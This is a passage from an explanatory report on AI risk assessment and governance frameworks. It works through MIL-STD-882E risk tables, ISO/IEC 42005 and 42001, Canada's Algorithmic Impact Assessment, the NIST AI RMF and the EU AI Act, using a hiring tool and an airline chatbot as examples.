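| Occasional | 0.001 to 0.01 | 20 to 200 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | 0.000001 to 0.001 | Fewer than 20 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Below 0.000001 | Almost certainly none | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

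A sixth level, "eliminated", is for hazards that no longer exist. Under the standard, no amount of training or warning can move a hazard into this level.

Khlaaf's "occasional" band extends up to 0.1, so it also takes in everything the standard calls "probable".

### The hiring tool as a worked example

Suppose the employer receives 20,000 applications and, for every 200 applicants, the tool rejects one whom a careful recruiter would have invited to an interview. That is 100 people and a rate of 0.005, which is "occasional" in both sets of bands. A hundred people count as "many individuals", so the severity is critical. The table gives a risk level of Serious.

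The next table shows what happens if the team has misjudged the rate or the severity.

| Case | People wrongly rejected | Level with Khlaaf's band | Level with the standard's bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate: 0.005, critical | 100 | Serious | Serious |
| The rate is really 1 in 50 | 400 | Serious | High |
| The rate is really 1 in 2,000 | 10 | Medium | Medium |
| The team rates the severity as major | 100 | Medium | Medium |
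| The team rates the severity as catastrophic | 100 | High | High |

The number of victims can quadruple within Khlaaf's band without changing the result. The level changes from Serious to High under the standard's bands when the tool wrongly rejects 200 people instead of 199.

The original estimate is also inconsistent, because it takes the severity from all 100 people together but the likelihood from a single application. If the team counts single applications throughout, each error harms one person, so the severity is major and the level is Medium. If it counts whole hiring rounds, each round is almost certain to harm many people, so the severity is critical, the likelihood is frequent and the level is High. The same facts can therefore produce three different levels. The standard lets assessors count by flight hours, miles driven, years of service or another unit, but requires them to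 document the numerical definitions they use. An employer that borrows the table needs to document its definitions too.

An average rate can also hide who is harmed most. Suppose that 1,000 of the applicants are over 55, and that they receive 60 of the 100 wrongful rejections. Their rate is 6%, compared with about 0.2% for everyone else. Khlaaf explains that this pattern is likely because software failures are systematic, so the same flaw produces the same error whenever the conditions for it arise. Hardware parts often fail at random instead, as when radiation damages a component, and engineers can measure how often. An applicant with a long gap in employment may face near-certain rejection while most others face almost no risk. The team should score the hazard separately for each group that the tool might treat differently.

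After scoring a hazard, the team looks for controls. The standard ranks them from most to least effective: remove the hazard by design, reduce it by design, add protective features, add warnings, and rely on procedures and training. Deleting employment dates before the model receives a CV might remove this hazard. Training recruiters to watch for the problem is the weakest choice, and the standard advises against relying on it alone for critical hazards. Khlaaf would have the team rescore each hazard after adding controls, and repeat this until no undesirable risk remains.

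The standard requires a representative of the system's users to agree formally before anyone accepts a remaining risk that is Serious or High. An employer that copied this rule would consult the recruiters who use the tool but could leave out the applicants it can harm.

### Invented likelihoods and coarse tables

Critics of risk scoring object that the likelihoods are often guesses. The Department of Defense prefers representative data, but when assessors have none, it lets them choose a likelihood band by its verbal description, such as "likely to occur sometime in the life of an item". That choice is still a guess, though it looks less precise than a number such as 0.005.

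An employer can improve on this by measuring wrongful rejections. It could ask recruiters to reread a random 1,000 of the 20,000 applications without seeing the tool's ranking. If they found five wrongful rejections, the best estimate of the rate would be 0.005, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.0016 to 0.0116. That is roughly 30 to 230 people, so the level could still be Serious or High under the standard's bands. Recruiters will also disagree about who deserved an interview. The exercise is still worthwhile because it replaces a guess with a range and may reveal which applicants the tool treats badly. It would not work for harms so rare that a sample of 1,000 would probably contain none.

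The standard provides a way to plan software testing without estimating likelihood. It uses the severity of a possible accident and how much control the software has to determine how thoroughly developers must analyse and test that software. By this logic, a tool that rejects applicants on its own needs more testing than one that advises a recruiter who reads every application. The standard warns against confusing this measure with risk. A team can use it to decide where to put its effort, but not to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

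Coarse classes can also put hazards in the wrong order. Under the standard's bands, a 0.9% chance of losing $900,000 is a Medium risk and a 0.1% chance of losing $1 million is a Serious one, although the expected loss is $8,100 in the first case and $1,000 in the second. The table can reasonably be defended as a way to sort a long list quickly and decide who must approve what, as long as nobody treats the class as a measurement. The standard also allows organisations to adopt tailored tables with formal approval. The hiring team should report "about 100 people, perhaps 30 to 230" beside the word "Serious", because the person who accepts the risk can understand the number without knowing the table.

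### Impact assessment under ISO/IEC 42005

An impact assessment describes the whole system and the people it may affect, including those who benefit, whereas hazard scoring deals with one hazard at a time. The main international guidance is ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (ISO/IEC 42005), published in May 2025. It is for organisations of any size that develop, provide or use AI, so both the hiring tool's supplier and the employer could follow it.

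ISO recommends assessing a system throughout its life, from design to monitoring after release. The final draft, from January 2025, lists changes that should make an organisation consider a new assessment, including a new use or group of users, different data, a change in performance, a new law and a move into new locations. The organisation should reassess before it makes the change. For example, the employer would reassess the hiring tool before its supplier retrained the model on last year's hires. An organisation with many AI systems can assess each one briefly and reserve the full assessment for high-risk systems, provided it documents what it means by "high-risk".

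The assessment records the following:

- what the system does, its intended uses, and uses for which nobody designed it
- the data and its quality
- the algorithms and models
- where the system will operate, and in which languages
- the people and organisations with an interest in it
- its benefits and harms, including what happens if it fails or people misuse it
- the measures that address those harms and benefits

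Misuse here includes mistakes by well-meaning people. The draft defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as unintended use that results from "readily predictable behaviour of intended users". If the supplier meant the ranking only as a suggested order for reading applications, a busy recruiter who stops after the first 50 is misusing the tool in a foreseeable way. The recruiter then rejects everyone further down the list without reading their applications, even if the ranking is at least as good as the supplier promised.

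The assessment covers individuals, groups and society. The draft's definition of an interested party includes anyone who believes that a decision affects them, so a rejected applicant who suspects the tool played a part counts even if the suspicion is wrong. The draft also suggests labour representatives as possible contributors. *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, a summary by the law firm CMS, adds that assessors should evaluate the magnitude and likelihood of each impact. This gives impact assessments the same problem as hazard scores, because assessors may invent the likelihoods.

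ISO/IEC 42005 is guidance, and organisations cannot be certified against it as they can against its companion standard for management systems, ISO/IEC 42001. The draft says only that an organisation "should consider" reassessment after certain changes, although the law firm's summary says it "is required" and refers to "key requirements". Companies may still have legal duties, such as the fundamental rights impact assessment that EU law requires of some organisations using high-risk AI.

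*Impact Matters!* (2026), which proposes another assessment method, notes that ISO/IEC 42005 lists topics but no concrete questions. This lets the standard fit a hospital as well as a bank, but two employers could follow it for the same hiring tool and produce assessments that nobody can compare.

### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's federal government instead wrote the questions itself and assigned points to the answers. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to complete the questionnaire, called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before they put an automated decision system into production, and to publish the results. As of May 2026, the questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77, according to the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Departments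 answer them at the start of design and again just before production, then review the answers on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

A system's impact level depends on its risk points as a percentage of the maximum. Level I (little to no impact) goes up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75% and Level IV up to 100%. A department that earns at least 80% of the mitigation points deducts 15% of its risk score. Like the military table, the questionnaire has sharp boundaries, so a single mitigation point can change the level. If the hiring tool scores 49 risk points, or 29%, it falls in Level II. With 62 mitigation points, the deduction lowers its score to 24.6% and moves it to Level I, but with 61 it gets no deduction and stays in Level II.

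It also requires a department that does not know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm, but for risk questions it makes the system look safer because the department knows less about it.

The questionnaire's designers have repeatedly revised its questions and scoring since the directive took effect in April 2019, according to World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024). An earlier version had 51 risk questions and gave no points for the section about the system itself, which is now worth up to 17. Scores from different years are therefore not comparable.

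### A department that assessed itself

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which maintains the questionnaire, has also used it on its own recruitment. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, released on 28 February 2024 according to the Open Government Portal, covers a pilot of Knockri, an AI product that scores candidates' recorded interview answers. The pilot was for about 350 candidates for administrative and executive jobs.

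The team reported 33 of 126 possible risk points (26%) and 37 of 46 possible mitigation points (80.4%), using the maximums from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's earlier version of the tool. The risk score alone would have put the pilot in Level II. The mitigation score was just high enough for the deduction, which lowered the risk score to 28 points (22%) and put the pilot in Level I.

At least one of the pilot's 37 mitigation points is questionable. The team took a point for having undertaken a privacy impact assessment, but expected to complete it in April 2024, about two months after the results came out. "Undertaken" might include work in progress. Without that one point, the mitigation score would have been 78% and the pilot would have stayed in Level II.

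Some of the risk answers also understate the risk. The team answered that the system would not use personal information as input, although the input was recordings of candidates' voices, which the team calls personal information elsewhere in the same document. The department also published a separate *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary* for the tool. The team expected "little to no impact" on candidates' economic interests, partly because the number of job openings stays the same whatever the selection method. That is true of candidates as a group, but a person who misses out on a job because of a bad score loses a salary.

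The pilot's safeguards were good reasons for a fairly low rating. A human resources adviser was to review every candidate, whatever their score, and candidates could appeal or choose an in-person assessment. But Level I did not require the adviser's review, since it allows decisions "without direct human involvement".

Supporters of self-assessment can reply that the team knows the system best and that outsiders can check its published answers, as they can here. Canada also requires peer review at Levels II to IV. Guidance from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2025) lists university staff, civil society researchers and outside companies among the possible reviewers, and recommends consulting affected groups. But a department's own score determines whether it needs a reviewer, which weakens this safeguard. Generous answers matter most when a system belongs just above the boundary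 between Levels I and II, because they can move it down to Level I and so avoid review. An organisation that adopts a similar questionnaire should therefore send results near that boundary to someone outside the project. A private employer that does not publish its answers should be stricter still, because outsiders cannot correct them.

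## What organisation-wide frameworks require, and which framework covers which level

A team that scores its own system can be too generous, and it usually shows a borderline result to someone else only when a rule from above the team requires it. Governance frameworks describe the rules of this kind that an organisation needs. The two main ones are NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a free and voluntary list of outcomes, and ISO/IEC 42001, a standard that organisations can be certified against.

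### The four functions of the NIST framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) sets out 72 outcomes in 19 categories, grouped under four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. The organisation decides how to achieve each outcome, such as having a process for retiring AI systems safely. According to NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), Govern applies to all of an organisation's AI risk management, while the other three functions can apply to a specific system.

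The airline with the refund chatbot would work on the 19 Govern outcomes once for all its AI. It would write policies, assign roles, train its staff and business partners, and decide how often to review the whole process. It would also plan for the failure of any high-risk system it gets from another company. A plan covering all four of its AI tools would show that they depend on the same call-centre staff in an outage. Some Govern outcomes, such as the one on a "safety-first mindset", are harder to check than a plan.

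In Map, which has 18 outcomes, a team describes one system and its surroundings. For the chatbot, this includes its purpose, its users, the relevant laws, the limits of its knowledge, the components from other companies and the people who oversee it. The team also estimates the likelihood and size of each effect on people, including the benefits. It might discover that the chatbot has no reliable information about refunds for cancelled trips. NIST expects the team to know enough after Map to make a first decision on whether to go ahead.

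A few Map outcomes concern the organisation, including one that calls for it to determine and document its risk tolerance. If the airline's leaders have not done this, the chatbot's team will have to guess how many wrong answers the leaders would accept.

Measure is the largest function, with 22 outcomes. The team chooses ways to measure the risks it found in Map, starting with the most significant, and documents any that it cannot or will not measure. It tests the system for qualities such as reliability, safety, security, privacy and fairness, in conditions similar to real use, and monitors it after launch. Experts who did not build the system take part in regular assessments, and customers need a way to report problems and appeal against the system's outcomes.

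NIST prescribes no method for any of this. The fairness outcome, for example, calls for the team to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results, but it doesn't specify a statistic, a sample size or the largest acceptable difference between groups. A team that measured and documented how much more often the hiring tool wrongly rejects applicants over 55 would have achieved the outcome, even if the result was alarming.

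In Manage, which has 13 outcomes, the team responds to the risks. It decides whether the system does its job and whether to proceed, then chooses how to treat the most important risks. It also considers alternatives that do not use AI. The airline could, for instance, send customers with refund questions to its policy page. The team documents the risks that remain for users and for any company that acquires the system. It also makes sure that named people can switch the system off and that people affected by an incident hear about it.

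Organisations may select from the outcomes, and once governance is in place they may carry out the functions in any order. A companion document, the Playbook, suggests actions for each outcome, but these are voluntary too. A company's statement that it "follows the AI RMF" is therefore not very informative, because one company could say this after working through all 72 outcomes and another after writing a policy and an inventory. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page also lists a July 2024 profile for generative AI, which describes the risks specific to that technology and proposes actions.

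### The draft of version 2.0

NIST (2026) is revising version 1.0 and released a draft of its successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment on 9 December. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", but US federal agencies now use the term for AI in general, so the new name does not mean that the framework covers only very advanced systems. The draft keeps the names of the four functions, but the change from 1.0 to 2.0 indicates a major revision under version 1.0's numbering rules.

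Some of the changes stem from the White House's AI Action Plan, which in July 2025 directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. One of the six Govern categories in version 1.0 covers workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, so an organisation that copied the categories into its own policies will probably have at least one that no longer matches the framework. It can keep that policy, because the framework is voluntary. Until NIST finishes version 2.0, version 1.0 is the sensible one to work from.

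### How ISO/IEC 42001 works

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system. According to *A Guide to the ISO/IEC 42000 Series* by SGS, which sells certification, these cover establishing, implementing, maintaining and continually improving the system. If the airline adopted the standard, the work would go roughly as follows.

1. The airline chooses a scope, meaning the parts of its business and the AI activities that the management system will cover. It might include customer service and leave out recruitment.
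2. Its top managers adopt an AI policy, set objectives and give named people the responsibility and authority to carry them out.
3. It sets criteria for acceptable risk, then identifies and ranks its AI risks. It has to consider the consequences for individuals and society as well as for itself.
4. It assesses how its AI systems could affect people, perhaps with the guidance in ISO/IEC 42005, and uses the results in the risk assessment.
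5. It selects controls for the risks it wants to lower and compares them with Annex A, a list of 38 controls, to check that it has not overlooked a necessary one. It can add controls of its own.
6. It records its choices in a *statement of applicability*, which gives a reason for each control it includes or leaves out. Managers approve the plan for treating the risks and accept those that remain.
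7. It puts the controls into operation, and repeats the risk and impact assessments at planned intervals and before or after significant changes.
8. It audits itself, and top managers review the results.
9. It corrects what went wrong, looks for the causes and improves the system.

Part of the airline's statement of applicability might look like this.

| Control in Annex A | Included? | Airline's reason |
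|---|---|---|
| Event logs | Yes | Staff need to find out what the chatbot told a customer |
| Suppliers | Yes | The airline rents its models from other companies |
| Communication of incidents | Yes | Customers who received false refund information need to know |
| Data preparation | No | The airline does not train models |

An auditor might well question the last row, because the chatbot relies on a copy of the refund rules that somebody has to prepare and keep up to date.

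Like NIST's outcomes, the controls leave most technical choices to the organisation. The control on testing, for example, requires the airline to define how it will test an AI system and specify criteria for using those tests, but it sets no pass mark. An organisation can skip parts of the NIST framework, but one seeking a certificate under the standard has to meet all the requirements for the management system and justify every Annex A control it leaves out. An auditor can then check whether the airline did what it committed to do.

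### What a certificate shows

To obtain a certificate, the airline hires a certification body. The body's auditors first review the airline's documents and readiness, then visit to check whether staff work as the documents describe. A certificate normally lasts three years, with at least one smaller audit a year in between. It means the auditors found that the airline's management system met the standard within the stated scope.

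Certification is useful evidence about the organisation. A certified company should have someone in charge of AI risk, a record of its decisions and a way to correct its mistakes. A supplier without these things may still have a safe product, but it's less likely to notice when the product stops being safe.

The certificate is much weaker evidence about any particular application, partly because auditors work from samples. If the airline has 40 AI applications in scope and the auditors choose 6 at random to examine closely, the chatbot has a 15% chance of being chosen. Even if they choose it, they will mainly check that its team carried out the assessments the airline's process requires. They will not normally test the chatbot themselves with thousands of refund questions.

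The airline also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, within the limits of the law and the standard, so two certified airlines could accept very different rates of false answers. If the airline left recruitment out of the scope, its certificate provides no evidence about its hiring tool, though a job applicant who sees the certificate on the airline's website is unlikely to know this.

A business customer should therefore ask for the scope and the statement of applicability, and then for the risk assessment and test results of the application it plans to buy. If the supplier refuses to share some of these for security reasons, the customer can ask for a summary or run its own tests. The certificate also does not show that a product complies with the EU AI Act, as the next section explains.

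The value of a certificate also depends on the certifier, especially since the audited company chooses and pays it. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds AI-specific requirements, including what auditors must know about AI, to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. SGS expects these requirements to make audits reliable, although it has an interest in customers believing this. ISO/IEC 42006 can exclude auditors who know nothing about machine learning, but the audit still assesses the organisation and doesn't test its products.

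Certificates for AI systems themselves would need different schemes, and ISO/IEC 42007 gives guidance on developing them. If such schemes are developed, a buyer could ask for a certificate for the chatbot as well as for the airline.

### Guidance for boards, risk managers and security teams

Two older ISO documents cover parts of the same work. ISO/IEC 38507 (2022) explains how using AI affects the duties of boards and other governing bodies, including that they remain accountable for decisions in which AI plays a part. ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) applies the general risk process of ISO 31000 to AI. Risk managers can use it for a whole organisation or for one system from design to retirement. ISO presents both documents as companions to its standards on management systems and impact assessment. Both are guidance, so organisations cannot be certified against them. Like ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 covers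 harm to outsiders only if the company makes protecting them one of its objectives.

Megas, Cuthill and colleagues' draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (NIST IR 8596, 2025) is narrower, since it covers only security. It applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. For each security outcome in that framework, the draft gives considerations specific to AI. Under the outcome on managing identities, for example, it advises organisations to give each AI system its own traceable credentials, so they can tell which system took an action. The profile is for an organisation's whole security programme and is not meant to replace other frameworks.

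The profile is still at an early stage. Megas and colleagues published a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), from April, lists a fuller public draft and another workshop before the final version. In August, *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) still described comments that would inform the next draft. Organisations can already draw ideas from the profile, but it would be premature to write its priority ratings into a policy, because in April NIST was considering four options for these ratings, including dropping them.

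NIST is also writing "control overlays", which select and adapt security controls for particular types of AI. It plans separate volumes for predictive AI, generative AI, AI development and agents, with work running into early 2027. For each overlay, NIST assesses the security risks of a use case, looks for gaps in the existing controls and adapts the controls to fill them. It expects most of the controls to resemble those for other software. The method assumes an organisation already has a security programme with an explicit risk tolerance, so a company that adopts an overlay without such a programme will lack a basis for deciding which controls are strict enough.

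Another draft, *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), explains how information about risk reaches an organisation's leaders. Organisations can use risk registers to bring technology risks from individual systems into the risk profile of the whole enterprise. The draft covers AI along with other technology.

### When a voluntary framework has consequences

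A framework can matter even if nobody has to adopt it. The law firm Crowell & Moring argues in *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* that the Cyber AI Profile could become a de facto benchmark. Regulators, federal agencies and plaintiffs might use it to judge whether a company took enough care over security. This is a prediction from a firm that advises companies on such matters, and the profile is not final. But it's plausible, because courts need a standard for deciding what a careful company would have done.

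Supervisors can also write their own frameworks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks in the US, gives bank examiners a framework for evaluating how banks use AI in activities such as credit decisions, payments and customer service (OCC, 2026). The framework has 16 components, including the permitted uses of each system, human control, testing, suppliers and internal audit, and it suggests how to sort AI systems into risk tiers. A bank may treat the AI RMF as optional, but it will find it harder to ignore an examiner who asks about the same subjects.

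### Broad goals and missing methods

The case for broad frameworks is that they work for almost any organisation and any AI system. NIST intended the AI RMF for all AI technologies and for organisations of every size and sector. A hospital and a bank can therefore use the same terms when they deal with the same model supplier. Each can also keep its own sector's rules, because NIST advises organisations to follow any existing guidelines on acceptable risk.

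Broad goals also last longer than detailed instructions. Few companies used AI agents when NIST published version 1.0 of its framework in January 2023, but the outcome that people can deactivate a misbehaving system applies equally well to agents and credit-scoring models. Lists of attacks, such as MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP top ten, need much more frequent updates.

A common complaint is that these frameworks describe what an organisation should achieve but not how. A team can read all 22 Measure outcomes and still not know how many times to test its chatbot. NIST acknowledges that experts have not agreed on robust ways to measure AI risk, and it does not prescribe a risk tolerance. It also says that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable where people can't settle how much risk is tolerable.

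Part of the gap is therefore unavoidable, because NIST could not prescribe a reliable test that nobody had invented. But engineers already know how to draw a data flow diagram, state the conditions in which a system should work, and calculate how many trials a test needs, and a framework could require such steps without favouring any sector.

Users of the Cyber AI Profile raised similar concerns. Megas and colleagues report that themes at the January 2026 workshop included ideas for specific, risk-based guidance and for resources such as use cases. In April, NIST scheduled a discussion of what the draft meant by "standard cybersecurity practices apply" in its advice on some outcomes. An experienced security team can work with that phrase, but it gives a small company without such a team very little guidance.

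NIST has responded by writing more specific documents to go with its broad ones. These include the control overlays and the TEVV-Athlon Framework, a draft method for building evaluations of AI systems. According to *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (American National Standards Institute, 2026), the method has four stages and helps organisations design tests around their own objectives instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. In November, NIST (2026) also released a draft taxonomy of attacks on AI systems and ways to mitigate them, with a focus on agents. The taxonomy is open for comment until 18 December.

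Without waiting for these drafts, an organisation can use a broad framework to list the decisions it needs to make, and write the missing methods into its own policy. The airline could require every team that calls a language model to apply STRIDE and the OWASP list, and to try each prompt injection at least 150 times. It could also require an impact assessment for any system that helps decide what happens to a person. The teams would then have instructions to follow, and an internal auditor could check whether they had followed them.

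### Frameworks by level

Of the frameworks in the table, only ISO/IEC 42001 leads to a certificate for a company that uses AI, and that certificate covers the organisation's management system. A customer who wants evidence about one application has to ask for the output of one of the methods in the table's application rows. The table leaves out the EU AI Act, which the next section covers.

| Framework or method | Level | What is assessed | What comes out | Who uses it | Certified or enforced? |
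|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF 1.0 | Both | The organisation's processes (Govern) and each AI system (Map, Measure, Manage) | Policies, roles, test results and documented decisions | Any organisation | Neither; voluntary |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisation | The AI management system within a chosen scope | Policy, risk and impact assessments, statement of applicability | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI | Certificate available |
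| ISO/IEC 42006 | Organisation | Bodies that certify to ISO/IEC 42001 | Evidence that a certifier is competent | Certifiers and those who accredit them | Used in accrediting certifiers |
| ISO/IEC 38507 | Organisation | The governing body's oversight of AI | Clearer duties for the board | Boards and their advisers | Neither; guidance |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Both | AI risks to objectives | A risk management process adapted to AI | Risk managers | Neither; guidance |
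| Cyber AI Profile (draft) | Organisation | The security programme | A list of security outcomes with AI considerations | Security managers | Neither; voluntary |
| OCC framework | Organisation | A bank's use of AI | Examiners' findings | US bank examiners | Used in bank supervision |
| NIST control overlays (in development) | Application | Security of one type of AI system | An adapted set of controls | Security staff and developers | No certificate |
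| TEVV-Athlon (draft) | Application | An AI system's performance against chosen objectives | A custom set of tests | Evaluators | Neither; voluntary |
| STRIDE | Application | Each part of a data flow diagram | A list of threats | Development teams | Neither |
| OWASP lists | Application | Common weaknesses in language-model applications and agents | Weaknesses to fix, with remedies | Developers | Neither |
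| MITRE ATLAS | Application | Exposure to known attack techniques | Attack scenarios to test | Security specialists | Neither |
| MAESTRO | Application | Seven layers around an agent | Threats within and across layers | Security engineers | Neither |
| PHANTOM-B | Application | The parts of a system that involve a language model | A short list of threats | Teams that call a model | Neither |
| Khlaaf's operational design domain | Application | The conditions in which a system should work | A stated domain and a list of hazards | Safety assessors | Neither |
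| MIL-STD-882E | Application | Hazards of one system | Risk levels and required approvals | US defence programmes and contractors | Enforceable through contracts |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Application | One system's effects on people and society | A documented impact assessment | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI | Neither; guidance |
| Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment | Application | One automated decision system | A published score and impact level | Canadian federal departments | Mandatory for those departments |

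## How the EU AI Act separates duties for a product from duties for an organisation

The EU AI Act requires risk assessment at both levels for the AI systems it classes as high-risk. Evas explains that the Act belongs to the same family of laws as the EU's rules on toys, machinery and medical devices, so it starts from the product. A company has to show that a system meets the legal requirements before selling it. High-risk systems come in two groups. The first includes some AI in products regulated by the product safety laws listed in Annex I. The second covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including filtering job applications and evaluating candidates.

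The hiring tool that marks people down for gaps in employment is therefore high-risk. Its supplier is the *provider*, which develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name. The employer that uses it is the *deployer*. An employer that builds such a tool for its own use is both provider and deployer.

| | Article 9 | Article 17 | Article 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Risk management system | Quality management system | Fundamental rights impact assessment |
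| Who does it | Provider | Provider | Some deployers, mainly public bodies |
| Subject | One AI system | The provider's organisation | One AI system as one deployer uses it |
| When | Throughout the system's life, with tests before sale | Before sale and for as long as the provider supplies the system | Before first use, with updates when something relevant changes |
| Resulting document | Risk records and test results for that system | Written policies, procedures and instructions | An assessment, with the results sent to the authorities |

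### Article 9: a risk process for each system

The hiring tool's supplier would carry out Article 9 roughly as follows.

1. It identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. These include discrimination against people who stopped work to raise children, and recruiters who trust the ranking too much. If the tool learns from past hires, they also include a feedback loop, because the tool helped to choose those people.
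2. It estimates and evaluates each risk, and considers whether the tool is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups.
3. It chooses measures in an order similar to the US military standard's. It removes or reduces the risk by design as far as is technically feasible, then adds controls for what remains, and finally gives employers information and, where appropriate, training.
4. It tests the tool before sale, against measures and thresholds that it set beforehand.
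5. After sale, it collects data on how the tool performs and uses them to evaluate the risks again.

For the fourth step, the supplier could prepare 2,000 pairs of CVs that are identical except that one has a gap in employment. It might decide in advance to accept at most 20 pairs (1%) in which the gap moves the applicant into the rejected group. The Act requires thresholds suited to the system's purpose but gives no numbers, so the supplier has to justify its choice of 1%.

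### Article 17: a quality system for the provider

Article 17 applies to the supplier's organisation. In EU product law, "quality" means the level of safety and other public objectives that the legislation pursues, so a tool that is popular with recruiters can still be of poor quality in this sense.

The supplier must document how it will comply with the law, control the design of its systems, test them and manage data. It also needs procedures for reporting serious incidents, dealing with authorities, keeping records and securing its supplies, and a statement of who is accountable for what. For the hiring tool, these documents should state who can approve a release when the CV test fails and who must act when an employer reports a suspicious pattern of rejections.

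A supplier that sells a CV ranker, an interview scorer and a tool for targeting job adverts could run one quality management system for all three, but it would need a separate Article 9 risk management process for each. Article 17 connects the two levels by requiring the quality system to cover risk management. The supplier's general procedure might require a fairness test for every product, and the CV ranker's file would contain its result.

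The provider must also keep monitoring a system after sale and have a plan for doing so. The Commission was due to adopt a binding template for these plans, but a 2026 amendment replaced the template with guidance due by 2 September 2027, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

An employer that only buys the tool has no duty under Article 17. Deployers of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions and assign competent people to oversee it, but these duties apply only to that system. One of the few duties that covers all of a deployer's AI use concerns staff knowledge, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened it. Companies now have to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, whereas the original Act expected them to ensure a sufficient level of it. Most companies that buy AI can therefore comply with the Act without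 an organisation-wide management system like the one in ISO/IEC 42001.

### Article 27: an impact assessment by some deployers

In the 2024 text of the Act, Article 27 applies to public bodies and to private companies that provide public services, for nearly all the uses in Annex III. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A private bank would therefore need an assessment for an AI system that scores borrowers, but normally not for its hiring tool.

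Suppose a city council buys the hiring tool. Before first use, it has to describe:

- how the tool fits into its recruitment, for instance that recruiters read the top 50 applications for each job
- how long and how often it will use the tool
- which groups of people the tool is likely to affect
- the specific harms those people could suffer, taking into account what the supplier has disclosed
- how its staff will oversee the tool
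- what it will do if the harms occur, including how applicants can complain

The council then reports the results to the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act. In a similar case, the council can reuse an earlier assessment, including one by the supplier, but must update anything out of date.

The rule about reading only the top 50 shows why the supplier's work under Article 9 is not enough. The supplier can foresee that some recruiters will stop early, but only the council knows where its recruiters stop and how many people apply. A poor ranking does more harm when more people apply, because recruiters leave 10 applications unread if 60 people apply for a job and 1,950 if 2,000 apply.

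A private retailer that uses the same tool in the same way can harm applicants just as much, but Article 27 does not cover it. The narrow scope spares many small firms paperwork, and the retailer must still obey employment, equality and data protection law. However, those laws may not lead it to examine the cut-off before it starts rejecting people. A private employer can close this gap voluntarily by answering the same six points as the council, perhaps with help from ISO/IEC 42005.

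### The standards for Articles 9 and 17

The articles set goals but mostly don't specify how to meet them. According to the European Ombudsman, EU product legislation has been confined to essential requirements since 1985, with technical details left to standards. For the AI Act, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards in ten areas.

EN 18286:2026 is the European standard for the quality management system in Article 17. BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) announced its publication on 24 July. The standard applies to providers in any sector and covers the whole life of their AI systems, including design, data, testing, documentation, monitoring after sale and change management. It covers only one of the ten areas and gives providers a method for organising their work, while most of the standards for the AI systems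 themselves are still missing. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) therefore overstates its effect by claiming that it "changes everything".

The standard for Article 9 exists only as a draft, prEN 18228, which the standards bodies sent out for comment in May 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the text of that draft, states that it "is not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". The draft therefore excludes financial loss to the supplier, but it covers damage to property or the environment when that damage can affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

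Under the draft, the hiring tool's supplier would follow the steps of Article 9 in more detail, for example by tracing how each hazard could lead to harm. It would judge each residual risk separately, then all of them together, since many small, acceptable risks might add up to an unacceptable one. The supplier would keep the results in a *risk management file*, a term the draft borrows from the standard for medical devices. The draft also makes management responsible for a policy on how to set the criteria for accepting risks, so even this product standard depends on decisions made above the product team.

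The draft requires objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. Two suppliers could therefore follow the standard with different limits, such as 1% and 3% of test pairs, as they could under ISO/IEC 42001. Bisconti and Galisai (2026) give the best argument for this freedom in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, which is that a miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose that general standards define the tests and sector-specific standards set the thresholds.

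Until such thresholds exist for recruitment, the provider chooses its own. The 2024 text also lets providers of recruitment systems assess their own compliance without an outside body. A threshold that is too lenient might therefore go unchallenged until an employer, a rejected applicant or an authority looks into it.

### What presumption of conformity changes

These standards are voluntary. The incentive to use them is *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities presume that a provider following a harmonised standard has met the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which have to disprove conformity. Without such a standard, the provider has to justify its own method.

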